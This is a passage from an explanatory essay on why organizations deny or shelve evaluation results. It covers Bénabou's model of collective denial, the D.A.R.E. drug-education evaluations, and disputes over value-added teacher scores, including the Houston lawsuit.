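| Stable outcomes at s = 0.25 | Both | Realism only |

The condition for two stable outcomes leads to the same conclusion. Its left side is 4 in both groups, while its right side is 8 when α is 0.2 and 2 when α is 0.8. The groups differ partly because of colleagues' influence on feelings, and partly because people whose payoff depends mostly on others bear little of the damage from their own mistakes, so denial harms them less to begin with.

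Worse news can strengthen a group's denial. It makes mistakes more harmful, which favors realism, but it also increases the damage that colleagues in denial can do, which makes the truth harder to accept. Bénabou shows that the second effect can be stronger when people depend closely on one another or started out very confident. He expects shared denial to be most common in ventures that combine a likely profit with a small chance of disaster, and among people who can't easily leave because their skills or professional reputations are tied to the project.

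He also derived a version in which people avoid information beforehand instead of distorting it afterwards. If colleagues who stay uninformed take risks that affect everyone, finding out becomes more frightening, so others also prefer not to know. An organization in that position might never commission an evaluation.

### Leaders and dissenters

Most organizations have a hierarchy, so people do not affect one another equally. If management ignores bad news and makes a foolish investment, workers may lose their jobs, but if a worker ignores the same news and tries too hard, management loses little. Workers therefore have a strong reason to deny bad news when their manager does, but their denial has little effect on the manager. When this imbalance is large enough, workers come to share their manager's consistent realism or denial without being ordered to, which Bénabou calls trickling down.

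Argyris also thought change has to start at the top, but for a different reason. He thought senior managers who reason defensively would see more openness from their subordinates as strange or even dangerous. Neither he nor Bénabou measured how beliefs spread through a hierarchy.

The model also shows why an organization might sincerely promise to protect dissenters and later silence them. In the example with α = 0.2, collective denial leaves each person 9.5 worse off than collective realism after bad news. Each person is also 1 worse off after good news, because people who always deny bad news can't be sure that good news is real. The average loss is 0.2 × 9.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.7, so before any news arrives, everyone would agree to a rule that makes denial harder, such as protecting whistleblowers or appointing a devil's advocate.

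If everyone has denied the bad news and the work is done, a dissenter who proves that the project is bad lowers each person's expected payoff from 6 to −10, which makes them feel worse by 4. The truth comes too late to prevent the loss, so nobody wants to hear it. People who foresee that the group will silence dissenters can expect their comfortable beliefs to last, which makes denial more attractive from the start. Protection for dissenters works only if the group can't withdraw it once the work is done.

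A dissenter who speaks up before the work begins could still save everyone from the loss. When s, the weight people place on hope, is 0.25, the group would be better off listening. But Bénabou points out that all its members would have to change course together, and that they may suspect the dissenter's motives. If s is high enough, facing the truth makes everyone feel worse off even at this stage.

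### From hope to self-image

The people in this model hope that a shared project will pay off, and their opinion of themselves plays no part. The model could be adapted to self-image, since Bénabou took its treatment of memory from earlier work with Jean Tirole on self-confidence, and he cites Eil and Rao's experiment on good and bad news. In the adapted model, s would have to measure the pleasure of thinking oneself competent or good, and colleagues' denial would have to make admitting failure more painful.

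Denial could spread this way if people identify with their group. A surgeon who accepts that an operation harms patients has more to face if the whole department is still performing it. Denial would not spread this way if a method were useless but displaced nothing better, because colleagues who kept using it would do no damage. Admitting a mistake may also be less shameful when colleagues admit it too. That would make both honesty and denial contagious even for a harmless method, but through a different mechanism from the one Bénabou's condition describes.

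To distinguish shared belief from pretense in real organizations, Bénabou suggests looking at what employees do when nobody is watching. Employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, held on average 58 percent of their pension portfolios in its stock. Most never moved the money, though they could have done so at almost any time.

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, applied this idea to people who packaged home loans into securities before the crash of 2007–2009. They used public records to trace the home purchases of 400 mid-level managers, mostly drawn from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference. They compared them with 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialize in real estate. If the managers had secretly known that a crash was coming, they should have sold their own homes or at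 least avoided buying more.

The managers did neither. In 2005 they bought about 12 second or more expensive homes per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 among the analysts and 8 among the lawyers. After adjustment for age and owning several homes, only the difference from the analysts was statistically significant. The managers also did worse than both groups on their homes overall. Their incomes had risen faster than the analysts', which could explain some of the buying, but Cheng and colleagues found little sign that the managers spent more cautiously relative to income.

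Most of these managers probably believed what they told their clients about housing. The study can't show that they got the belief from colleagues, or that they denied clear evidence, since even someone who weighed the facts fairly might have missed the bubble. An earlier draft by Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) suggests that real estate lawyers, who knew the market from outside the securities business, made better decisions about their own homes than the managers did.

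The final version also compares 78 of the managers with 136 analysts at the same 19 firms. The managers were still more eager buyers in 2002–2003 and 2006–2007, so a mood shared across the firm can't fully explain their optimism. Optimism was stronger among the people whose work depended on housing, and they had both their income and their professional judgment at stake.

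## Money, routine and reasonable doubt as other explanations

The managers who bought houses before the crash stood to lose income as well as pride by admitting prices were too high. Most people who get bad news about their work face a similar risk. Observers can easily blame pride for a reaction that money, public approval, habit or a weak study would have caused anyway.

### The rival explanations

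The psychologist Donald Campbell gave the classic account of political exposure in 1969. Officials who want money for a reform usually have to promise that it will work. They then have little to gain from an honest evaluation, since a good result only confirms what they promised and a bad one may lose them their jobs. Campbell called such people trapped administrators. A modest official who privately suspects that the reform is useless has the same reason to avoid a test, so this explanation doesn't depend on vanity. Campbell proposed that officials instead commit to solving the problem, and say at the start that they would try something else if the first attempt failed.

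Organizations also need the approval of outsiders. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that schools and agencies adopt many practices because the public and their funders expect them to. On this view, a school needs a drug program partly to show that it takes drug use seriously, and the program can do that whether or not it works. Martha Feldman and James March added in 1981 that organizations collect information partly to show that they make decisions rationally. An organization can show this by commissioning an evaluation, even if it never acts on the result.

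Routine may explain more cases. To act on a result, someone has to rewrite a form, retrain staff or find room in a budget, and this rarely becomes anyone's job when an evaluation report comes out. So people may never use a result even if they believe it and are pleased with it.

Finally, an organization may have good reasons to doubt the evaluation. The trial may have been small, measured the wrong outcome, or taken place somewhere very different. People with long experience of a method also have other evidence about it, and under Bayes' rule they should weigh a new study against that evidence. Researchers have their own interests too, and some sell competing programs.

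### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ on how an organization should treat flattering and threatening results of equal quality.

| Explanation | Flattering results | Threatening results | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-image | The organization uses them | It shelves them | People believe their own excuses, even when admitting failure would cost them nothing |
| Money and political exposure | It uses them | It shelves them | People may admit failure in private, and they change course when the funding changes |
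| Legitimacy | It publicizes them | It shelves them while outsiders still approve of the practice | The practice declines when it stops impressing outsiders |
| Routine | It shelves most of them | It shelves most of them | Uptake depends on how much work the change takes |
| Reasonable doubt | It uses the sound ones | It uses the sound ones | People criticize weak studies even when they like the results |

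Explanations based on money and pride predict the same treatment of results, so only the last column can distinguish them. Routine can also look like bias, because good news about an existing practice requires no work, while bad news requires stopping or replacing it. A fair test must therefore compare good and bad results that would take about the same effort to act on.

### Cities that shelved their own successes

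*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) came close to such a test. It followed up 73 randomized trials that 30 US cities had run between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, a group that uses psychology to improve official letters and emails. One trial, for example, tested whether a simpler letter got more people to pay overdue traffic fines. City staff had helped design the trials, and the legal and political objections had been resolved before the trials began. The team presented the results to each city, and the researchers later asked every department what it was now sending.

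Cities had adopted a tested message after only 20 of the 73 trials.

| Type of trial | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| New message did no better, or did worse | 25% |
| New message did better, but not significantly | 25% |
| New message did significantly better | 30% |
| Trial changed a message the city already sent | 67% (14 of 21) |
| Trial introduced a message the city had not sent before | 12% (6 of 52) |

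The self-image explanation predicts that officials will eagerly adopt their own successes. These officials let about 70 percent of their clear successes lapse, including two new messages that had improved the outcome by more than 20 percentage points. They had not simply forgotten the results, since 14 of the 15 contacts who said they remembered a result recalled it correctly.

Adoption depended most on whether the city already sent a letter of that kind. If it did, someone only had to change the wording. Nobody had the job of sending a new letter again, and the cities that didn't adopt one sent nothing at all. DellaVigna and colleagues also asked 118 researchers, government workers and others to predict the difference in adoption between existing and new letters. They guessed 11 percentage points on average, but the actual difference was 55.

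Printing costs can't explain the gap, because it was just as large for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send. The gap also appeared between trials in the same city, so differences in how well cities are run can't fully explain it. When officials rated what would help them adopt successful messages, they rated priority from decision-makers highest, and stronger evidence and reminders lowest. One official said that if a manager doesn't expect staff to work on evaluations, "it falls off their priority list".

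Cities did respond to evidence when routine was not an obstacle. After trials of existing letters, they adopted 90 percent of the messages that had done significantly better and 45 percent of the others, though this comparison is based on only 21 trials.

Few people build their self-image around the wording of a utility bill, so the study doesn't show that pride is harmless. But the cities ignored most of the favorable results they had helped to produce, so an organization that ignores an unfavorable result may be treating it like any other. Blaming self-image would require some evidence that the organization would have acted on a welcome result.

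### What Brazilian mayors did with research

The city study recorded what officials did but not what they believed. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues asked 764 Brazilian municipal officials, most of them mayors, how much they thought an early childhood program would raise children's test scores in their own municipality. Officials who then learned the result of a trial from Jamaica, Colombia or the United States estimated the effect again.

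On average, officials moved about a third of the way from their own estimate toward the study's result. A mayor who expected a gain of 0.5 standard deviations and read about a gain of 0.2 would lower the estimate to about 0.4. Officials moved about as far toward disappointing results as toward encouraging ones (0.31 and 0.33 of the gap). Those whose municipalities already ran such programs were willing to give up more to see the results, although they had the most to lose from bad news.

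The officials also gave more weight to larger studies, as people with reasonable doubts should, but the difference was too small. The Colombian trial had about 11 times as many children as the Jamaican one. A perfect statistician would have given it about 11 times as much weight relative to prior beliefs, but the officials gave it 1.8 times as much.

Averages can hide stubborn individuals, and 28 percent of the officials did not change their estimates at all. Some may have been very sure of their first answer. Others may have changed their minds too little to show up in the survey, which recorded answers in steps of 0.1. Hjort and colleagues note that a similar exercise by Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville did find that policy professionals gave more weight to good news. The evidence on officials is therefore as mixed as the laboratory evidence on beliefs about oneself. The Brazilian studies also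 concerned programs in other countries, so a poor result did not mean that a mayor had failed.

A second experiment tested whether research changes policy. Hjort and colleagues invited about half of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on trials in which reminder letters to taxpayers had worked well. Fifteen to 24 months later, 32 percent of municipalities in the control group were sending reminders, and attending the session raised the chance of sending them by 10 percentage points. Mayors who could not run for reelection responded about as much as those who could, so fear of voters does not seem to have made much difference.

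The mayors heard only good news, about a cheap policy that few people would oppose. Giving up an existing program would be harder. When DellaVigna and colleagues reanalyzed the data, they found signs that the session had a much larger effect on municipalities that already sent letters. This is what we would expect if routine were the explanation, but other models also fitted the data.

In the 1970s, Weiss asked mental health officials and administrators to rate summaries of 50 studies, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluation's Impact*, notes from a lecture she gave. She expected them to prefer research that agreed with their beliefs, but they rated studies that challenged their agency's policy as more useful, since a study that confirmed what everyone believed was not news. However, she had asked what they would rely on if the issue came up, and saying they would welcome a challenge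 is easier than giving up a program. She presented D.A.R.E. as an example of the opposite response.

### The evidence against D.A.R.E.

The people who ran D.A.R.E. had jobs, political support and years of work at stake. After a 1986 study for the National Institute of Justice reported positive results, the Justice Department gave D.A.R.E. $140,000 to expand nationwide, according to Youth Today. By 1992 Congress was setting aside $10 million for it. Politicians liked to pose with D.A.R.E. children and officers. *Evaluating DARE* (Aniskiewicz and Wysong, 1990) considered the program's success partly as symbolic politics.

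William Hansen designed Project Smart, a Los Angeles program that preceded D.A.R.E. He told Youth Today that D.A.R.E. had copied a version of his lessons that his team had already overhauled because it wasn't working. D.A.R.E.'s curriculum developer later admitted using a slightly altered version of Project Smart.

In 1991 the National Institute of Justice hired the Research Triangle Institute to review the D.A.R.E. evidence. *Just Say No to D.A.R.E* (Rosenbaum, 2007) recounts that D.A.R.E. America had encouraged the Justice Department to commission a national assessment, expecting it to silence the critics. The organization told its state coordinators that the study "will give us ammunition". It was therefore willing to trust this review until it saw the results.

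For *Past and Future Directions of the D.A.R.E. Program*, Ringwalt, Greene and colleagues (1994) surveyed state coordinators and school districts, visited schools, and looked for every evaluation of D.A.R.E.'s main course. They then combined the results of the eight most rigorous evaluations and compared them with results for other prevention programs. Ennett, Tobler and colleagues (1994) report in *A Meta-Analysis of Project DARE Outcome Evaluations* that the effects on drug use ranged from .00 to .11. Researchers conventionally call an effect of .2 small.

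The team presented early results at a conference in San Diego in March 1993 and spent most of a day discussing them. The researchers took D.A.R.E. America's comments into account in their final report, but the organization still fought the study. The National Institute of Justice declined to endorse the report, but the *American Journal of Public Health* published the analysis of drug use after its own review. The journal's decision makes it less likely that the main finding was unsound, though the institute's peer reviewers may have objected to other parts of the much longer report.

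A reasonable objection to the 1994 review was that it measured drug use immediately after the course, when the pupils were about 11 and few would have been using drugs anyway. Longer studies soon resolved this objection. GAO's *Youth Illicit Drug Use Prevention* (2003) covers six evaluations, based on studies in Kentucky, Colorado and Illinois, that followed pupils for two to ten years. None found a significant difference in illegal drug use between pupils who took D.A.R.E. and those who didn't.

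These studies had limits too. In three of the six evaluations, the comparison pupils received other drug education, so D.A.R.E. was being compared with another course. The Kentucky researchers had lost touch with almost half their pupils after five years. Most research on D.A.R.E. also tested the version taught before a modest revision in 1994. The three studies could have missed a small benefit, but their results agreed, and by then supporters had little good evidence for the course.

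Rosenbaum's Illinois study compared 18 schools that taught D.A.R.E. with 18 that didn't. Newspapers focused on the higher drug use among suburban pupils who took D.A.R.E., a difference of 3 to 5 percentage points. GAO counts the study as showing no significant difference overall. A harmful effect in one subgroup could easily be due to chance. D.A.R.E. America therefore had good reason to question the headlines, but less reason to question the overall result, which matched those from Kentucky and Colorado.

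### How D.A.R.E. America responded

An organization with honest doubts would have applied the same standards to favorable studies. Richard Clayton, a prevention researcher, told Youth Today that one favorable study D.A.R.E. America promoted "wouldn't get a C minus in an undergraduate class". The organization's website quoted Rosenbaum's finding that the course had some benefits but left out that those benefits had faded. Its head, Glenn Levant, dismissed critical evaluations as superficial and accused researchers of favoring drug legalization. Reasonable doubt can't explain this pattern, though money and pride both can.

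Levant also complained, more fairly, that some of the researchers who advised D.A.R.E. mainly wanted him to buy programs they had developed themselves. D.A.R.E. discussed deals with two competing programs, but neither deal went through.

Pressure on D.A.R.E.'s funding grew in 1997. Several cities had dropped the course, and Congress passed a budget that gave recipients of federal drug prevention grants two years to show that their programs worked. In May 1998, D.A.R.E. executives met their critics at a Washington hotel with a professional mediator. Youth Today attributes the meeting to federal pressure, while Berman and Fox write that D.A.R.E. had asked the government to step in. Levant did not attend. Rosenbaum demanded that D.A.R.E. remove the misleading quotations from its website, and its executive director agreed that day. The two sides then began to discuss improvements.

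They met again in New York that October and outlined a new course for older pupils and a long-term trial to test it. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large health charity, later agreed to pay $13.7 million for both.

Reginald Robinson, a Justice Department official involved in the talks, said money was very important to D.A.R.E.'s decision to agree to a redesign, while Levant said fear of losing federal funds had nothing to do with it. The timing supports Robinson, since D.A.R.E. had disputed the research for years and agreed only after Congress threatened its funding.

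Money is a weaker explanation for what Levant did next. In August 1999, when D.A.R.E. had already agreed to redesign the course, he called a ten-year follow-up from Kentucky "voodoo science". The following February he said there was no need to evaluate D.A.R.E. because it used proven teaching techniques. These remarks were bound to annoy the researchers whose cooperation he needed. He may have wanted to protect sales of the old course, which schools were still teaching, but hurt pride seems at least as likely.

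D.A.R.E.'s leaders were in something like Campbell's trap, since they had promised that the course would reduce drug use. Federal officials valued D.A.R.E.'s training system and its network of police officers, and they decided to "mend it, not end it". This gave the leaders a way out, because D.A.R.E. could drop its lessons and still survive as an organization.

The new course did not settle the argument. Early results in 2002 showed small improvements in pupils' attitudes and their skill at refusing drugs. Then Hurricane Katrina scattered the pupils in New Orleans, and the researchers found that pupils in the control group were getting other drug education. Frank Pegueros, by then D.A.R.E.'s executive director, told Berman and Fox that he doubted anyone was ready to test a prevention course rigorously in the real world. Rosenbaum thought this was an excuse, because every study of drug prevention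 faces the same problem with control groups. In 2007 D.A.R.E. agreed to use a different course, called "keepin' it REAL", in middle schools.

### Why some school districts kept the course

School officials had not invented D.A.R.E., and most had less to lose from admitting that it didn't work. Weiss and her team chose states where researchers had already run large evaluations, so that local officials would probably have heard the results. Many officials who had heard them still gave sensible reasons for keeping D.A.R.E.

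Some of those who kept the program had never expected an hour a week in fifth or sixth grade to change what teenagers did five years later. They kept it for the ties it built with the police, which led the police and the schools to cooperate on other matters. The trials were not designed to measure these benefits.

Rosenbaum rejected such reasons because D.A.R.E. had been "marketed and sold exclusively for its drug prevention benefits". That is a fairer criticism of D.A.R.E. America than of a district that had wanted those ties from the start. But even such a district might have spent the time and money on a course that reduced drug use, or found a cheaper way to introduce children to police officers.

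The claim that the local version of D.A.R.E. was better than the ones in the trials is a weaker argument. Those trials averaged results across dozens of schools, so if most schools had taught the course unusually well, the average would have been better. A few districts could have been right, but not most of them. The claim also lets officials accept the research while still thinking well of their own schools, so it best fits the self-image explanation.

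Weiss's study doesn't show how much of the officials' reasoning was rational and how much was rationalization. She said that people who liked D.A.R.E. tended to make excuses for it, while those who disliked it seized on the bad results. In one Kentucky district, the city manager and a police lieutenant dropped the course after reading newspaper stories that confirmed what they already thought. They weren't necessarily biased, because a skeptic needs less evidence than a believer to conclude that something doesn't work.

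By the time of Weiss's study, about eight years after the first negative evaluations, many of the districts had cut back or ended the course, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes. Weiss thought the research had slowly changed people's minds, but also that teenage drug use no longer felt like the crisis it had been in the early 1980s. The second reason fits the legitimacy explanation, since a district gains less from showing concern about a problem the public has stopped worrying about.

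### The federal list

Federal money changed some districts' minds faster. In January 2001 the Education Department published a list of nine "exemplary" and 33 "promising" prevention programs that did not include D.A.R.E. Berman and Fox trace the list to a preliminary document from 1998 and write that Congress made it part of federal law in 2002, over D.A.R.E.'s strong objections. Many local officials mistakenly thought the law forbade districts to use unlisted programs, and this was an important reason some dropped D.A.R.E.

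This is imposed use, because the government made the rule a condition of its grants. The grants were large enough to matter, at about $439 million to the states in 2000. The rule may also have spared officials embarrassment, since a superintendent who had defended D.A.R.E. for years could drop it because the government seemed to require the change, without admitting to having been wrong.

Whether pupils were better off depended on what replaced D.A.R.E., and the lists of approved programs had serious flaws. Developers could submit their own programs and supporting evidence for review. Health department officials told GAO that this process favored programs that were cheap and easy to test, and discouraged developers from submitting broader changes to schools or communities. By October 2002, one federal agency had approved 41 of 718 submissions.

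Weiss then worked with Gandhi, Murphy-Graham and colleagues on *The Devil Is in the Details* (2007), which reviewed the evidence used to select five model programs for seven such lists. It found limited evidence of substantial effects on drug use, and very few studies that showed such effects in the longer term.

After reanalyzing data on D.A.R.E., the researchers Dennis Gorman and Charles Huber suggested that many approved programs might differ from it mainly in how researchers had analyzed and reported the results, according to Berman and Fox. D.A.R.E. America cited this work to argue that it had faced a higher standard than its competitors, and it may have been right. Some districts may have given up a course that good studies had found ineffective for one that nobody had tested as rigorously.

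## Value-added scores for teachers

Unlike the studies of D.A.R.E., which tested a course, a value-added score tests one teacher. It estimates how much that teacher raises pupils' test results compared with an average colleague. Between 2009 and 2017, 44 American states overhauled teacher evaluation, and many of the new systems used value-added scores or simpler measures of pupils' progress. Teachers' unions, whose members had jobs and professional pride at stake, fought the change, and some of their criticisms of the scores were right.

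### How a score is computed

Some classes start the year far ahead of others, so a fair comparison of teachers can't use pupils' raw results. A value-added model begins by predicting each pupil's result, much as report cards on surgeons allow for how sick the patients were. *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2013) bases its predictions mainly on the pupil's mathematics and English results from the year before. It also uses the pupil's age, gender, ethnicity, absences and suspensions, as well as class size and classmates' earlier results.

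Researchers then subtract each pupil's predicted result from the actual result. The average of these differences across the class is the teacher's raw score, which researchers express in standard deviations of pupils' results.

Luck affects the raw score, because a few pupils who guess well or sleep badly can move the average of a small class. The last step corrects for this by pulling the raw score toward zero, which stands for the average teacher:

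value-added score = reliability × raw score

reliability = V / (V + N/m)

V is the variance of the real differences between teachers, N is the variance of the noise in one class's average, and m is the number of classes. As m grows, the reliability rises toward 1 and the correction shrinks.

If a teacher's pupils score on average 0.20 standard deviations below their predicted scores, and the reliability is 0.4, the teacher's value-added score is 0.4 × −0.20 = −0.08. The model attributes the other 0.12 of the shortfall to chance. A reliability of 0.4 is realistic for one year of data, since Chetty and colleagues found 0.43 for elementary school mathematics.

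The table shows what happens if later classes do just as badly, assuming that the teacher's real effect stays the same and that teachers' real effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.14, Chetty and colleagues' estimate for mathematics.

| Classes taught | Reliability | Value-added score | Chance the teacher is really above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.08 | 23% |
| 2 | 0.57 | −0.11 | 11% |
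| 3 | 0.67 | −0.13 | 5% |

There is still almost a one-in-four chance that a teacher who has had one bad year is above average. Teachers also change over time, so old classes are a poorer guide than recent ones. Chetty and colleagues found that in elementary school mathematics, the reliability of a single year's results fell to 0.25 for predicting performance seven years later.

### The dispute over bias

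The method works only if the prediction accounts for everything that makes one class easier to teach than another. Principals don't assign pupils at random. They may give a disruptive child to the teacher who copes best with disruption, and if the model lacks data on the disruption, that teacher's score will fall.

In 2010 the economist Jesse Rothstein published the best-known test for bias in value-added scores. A fifth-grade teacher can't affect what pupils learned in fourth grade, but the usual models showed fifth-grade teachers having large "effects" on their pupils' fourth-grade progress. Rothstein concluded that schools were sorting pupils in ways the models did not account for, so the scores could not be attributed to the teachers. Koedel, Mihaly and Rockoff review the replies in *Value-Added Modeling* (2015). In the most damaging reply, Goldhaber and Chaplin showed that Rothstein's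 test can indicate bias even when the scores are unbiased.

A more direct check is to assign classes at random and see whether teachers' earlier scores predict the results. Thomas Kane and colleagues did this for the Measures of Effective Teaching project, which reported in 2013. They rated teachers in an ordinary year, mostly on value-added, and then randomly assigned classes to teachers within the same school. If the ratings were accurate, two teachers whose ratings differed by 0.10 standard deviations should have had new pupils whose results differed by the same amount. The actual difference was about 0.10 in mathematics and 0.07 in reading.

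Neither figure differed significantly from the prediction, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out fairly large biases. The experiment also included only teachers whose principals were willing to swap their classes, and it provides little evidence about comparisons between schools.

Chetty and colleagues got a more precise answer by studying staff changes in a large city's schools, using records on about 2.5 million pupils from 1989 to 2009. When a strong fourth-grade teacher leaves a school, the teacher's score predicts how much worse the next fourth grade should do. Actual changes matched these predictions to within 2.6 percent, and the true error was unlikely to exceed 9.1 percent. This accuracy came mostly from including pupils' prior test results, since models that left them out were off by more than 40 percent. Adding parents' income, savings and marriage details from tax records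 made almost no difference.

Rothstein objected in 2014 that these staff changes coincided with changes in pupils' results from the previous year, before the new teacher had taught them. Chetty and colleagues replied that this was mostly an artifact, since a teacher who moves from fourth to fifth grade, for example, may have taught some of the same children the year before. The argument was still going on when Koedel and colleagues wrote their review. They found no direct evidence of substantial bias, though one of them, Rockoff, had also co-written the study with Chetty.

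In a companion paper, Chetty and colleagues followed pupils into adulthood. According to Koedel and colleagues, pupils of teachers with high scores were more likely to go to college, earned more and were less likely to have children as teenagers. This is evidence of the scores' construct validity, because a teacher who only drilled pupils for the test would be unlikely to have such effects.

### Objections that hold whatever the motive

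People on both sides had interests in the outcome, though that doesn't make their arguments wrong. Unions were defending their members' jobs. Raj Chetty became an expert witness in *Vergara v. California*, a lawsuit against that state's job protections for teachers, and his co-author John Friedman became one for Houston's school district. They and Rockoff disclosed both roles in their reply to Rothstein.

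The claim that sorting pupils makes the scores meaningless is now weak for mathematics and English in grades four to eight, where researchers have tested it, though it was reasonable in 2010. High schools sort pupils more strictly, so the results may not apply there.

Critics are right that value-added scores are noisy. Koedel and colleagues report correlations between one year's scores and the next that range from 0.18 to 0.64, depending largely on the model. Defenders answer that performance measures for salespeople and baseball players are about as unstable, and that one year's score predicts a teacher's performance over a whole career better than it predicts the following year's. Both points are true and justify using the scores as one source of information, but they are less reassuring to a teacher who may lose a job over one bad year. A model that is accurate on average can also be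 wrong about individual teachers.

Critics are also right that the scores measure only part of teaching, and that high stakes can distort them by encouraging teachers to cheat or teach to the test. Chetty and colleagues made the second point themselves, and most of their data came from years before the state reforms.

People with no teaching job to protect raised similar concerns. The American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (2014) did not oppose the scores, but it warned, in excerpts published by the National Education Policy Center, that they typically measure correlation and that an effect credited to a teacher may come from something the model leaves out. The association wanted users to see the margins of error and to check how much the scores change when a different test is used. The American Educational Research Association's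 *AERA Issues Statement on the Use of Value-Added Models* (2015) cautioned against using the scores for high-stakes decisions about teachers.

The Value-Added Data for Teachers Research Team, the academics who advised New York City on its scores, supported the technical quality of the work in its *Statement on the New York City Teacher Value-Added Model* (2008) but did not endorse any particular use for accountability, promotion or tenure. A teacher who accepted the statistics but opposed dismissals based on them would have held much the same position.

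### What New York principals did with the scores

*Information and Employee Evaluation* (Rockoff, Staiger and colleagues, 2011) describes a trial in which New York's school district tested how principals would react to value-added scores before giving the scores to all of them. In the summer of 2007, 223 principals volunteered and rated their teachers on a six-point scale. The researchers then randomly chose 112 of the principals to receive value-added reports, and all but 16 of those chosen attended the training required to get the reports. The following spring, the principals rated the same teachers again.

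More than three-quarters of these principals strongly agreed that they could tell their better teachers from their worse ones, but their ratings agreed only loosely with the value-added scores. A teacher who scored one standard deviation higher in value-added had an initial rating about 0.2 standard deviations higher.

The reports changed principals' minds somewhat. Among teachers whom principals had first rated the same, a score one standard deviation higher raised the second rating by 0.123 standard deviations in the group that received reports, compared with 0.017 in the other group, which is indistinguishable from zero. Principals gave more weight to scores with narrow margins of error and less to scores for teachers they had supervised for years, as Bayes' rule implies they should. Only the mathematics scores had a clear effect, perhaps because the English test took place in January,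 which made it harder to tell which teacher deserved the credit.

The reports also affected which teachers stayed. In the schools that received them, mathematics teachers whose scores were one standard deviation lower were about 4 percentage points more likely to leave. Pupils' mathematics results improved slightly more in those schools, by 0.024 standard deviations, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

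The principals' reaction seems unlike the denial in Kahneman's story about the investment firm, perhaps partly because the news was about somebody else. A low score for one teacher does not discredit a principal's own work, although it can show that the principal misjudged that teacher. The principals had also volunteered, and their second ratings were confidential and had no consequences. Rockoff and colleagues estimated a single response to good and bad surprises, so their estimate could not show whether principals believed the good ones more readily.

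In the confidential survey, New York principals placed about 5 percent of their teachers in the bottom quarter of the profession and another 17 percent in the next quarter up. But the city's official evaluations had only two grades, and 98 percent of teachers received "Satisfactory."

### Ratings that principals did not believe

Reformers hoped better evaluation systems would close this gap. In *Revisiting The Widget Effect*, Kraft and Gilmour (2017) collected ratings from 24 states that had adopted new systems with several grades. In the median state, schools rated about 3 percent of teachers below "Proficient," and in all but two states they gave the lowest grade to 1 percent or fewer. The share below Proficient ranged from 1 percent or less in Hawaii to 28.7 percent in New Mexico, too wide a range to be explained by real differences in teaching.

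Kraft and Gilmour then asked evaluators in a large northeastern school district, mostly principals and their deputies, how many of their school's teachers they privately thought were below Proficient and how many they predicted would be rated that way. The researchers compared both answers with the ratings the schools later gave.

| Share of teachers below Proficient | 2012–13 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|
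| In the evaluators' own opinion | 27.1% | 19.1% |
| As they predicted the ratings would show | 23.6% | 13.0% |
| In the actual ratings | 6.6% | 6.3% |

The district did not calculate value-added scores, so distrust of statistics can't have caused the gap. The evaluators weren't deceiving themselves about their teachers either, since they reported far more weak teaching than they recorded. By the third year they expected some of the inflation.

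In interviews with 24 principals, 14 cited lack of time as a reason for not giving low ratings, making it the most common reason. Principals who gave a low rating had to write an improvement plan, observe the teacher up to four more times and offer coaching. One elementary school principal rated some teachers Proficient in areas where they fell short because he was already busy with two or three who were worse. Other principals wanted to encourage promising beginners. Two worried about who they might get as a replacement from the district's pool of teachers without a post, and one had let a weak teacher keep a good rating in return for agreeing to leave.

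Six principals talked about how hard it was to tell people they had fallen short, and some described teachers in tears. No principal admitted to raising a rating to avoid such a conversation, but several suspected that others did. Self-image matters indirectly here, because principals may set aside their own judgment to spare someone else's pride. This resembles the defensive routines that Argyris described. The interviews suggest that workload mattered more, though principals might find it easier to admit being busy than being afraid of an argument.

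The principals' own self-image is a poor explanation by the previous section's test, because they held one opinion and recorded another. Routine and the burden of acting explain the difference better.

### Washington and Houston

Washington, D.C., made ratings harder to ignore. In 2009 its school district introduced IMPACT, which combined several measures of a teacher's work. Teachers with high ratings could earn bonuses and permanent raises, while those with low ratings could lose their jobs.

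Thomas Dee and James Wyckoff compared teachers who scored just below the cutoff for an acceptable rating with those just above it. The two groups were almost equally good, but only those below the cutoff faced dismissal if they did not improve. *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that the threat led more low-rated teachers to leave voluntarily and improved the performance of those who stayed by about 0.27 standard deviations.

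The What Works Clearinghouse (2014), a federal service that reviews education research, found that the 2013 working paper lacked the information needed to meet the Clearinghouse's standards. Reviewers could not check whether the two groups were similar at the start or how many teachers had dropped out of the analysis. Dee and Wyckoff also measured improvement by IMPACT's own ratings, so generous evaluators could have produced part of the improvement.

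From 2011 to 2016, value-added scores counted for a significant part of teachers' ratings in Houston's school district, according to Education Week (2017). In 2012 the district announced a goal of firing 85 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective, Courthouse News Service reported. The software company SAS Institute calculated the scores and kept its method secret, even from the district, so nobody there could check them.

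The Houston Federation of Teachers sued in 2014. Judge Stephen Smith wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) that there was nothing inherently objectionable about an employer wanting to measure performance, but that the secrecy was a problem. Public employees facing dismissal have a constitutional right to a fair procedure, and a teacher who couldn't see how the company had calculated a score couldn't show that it was wrong. Smith noted that a typing error or a fault in the computer code could produce a false score. He let this part of the case go to trial.

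The district settled that October. It paid $237,000 in legal fees and agreed to stop using the system, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). The ruling did not make value-added scores unlawful in general. A federal court in Tennessee had upheld their use the year before, according to Midpage's summary of the Houston case, *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017).

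Daniel Santos, one of the teachers who sued, had won awards for his teaching, but the district had rated him ineffective. After the settlement, he told the American Federation of Teachers that he had always been "proud of my teaching skills." Neither Santos nor the district could check his score, so he had good reason to reject it however he felt about it, though an observer could easily take his statement for wounded pride.

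### Pride or job security

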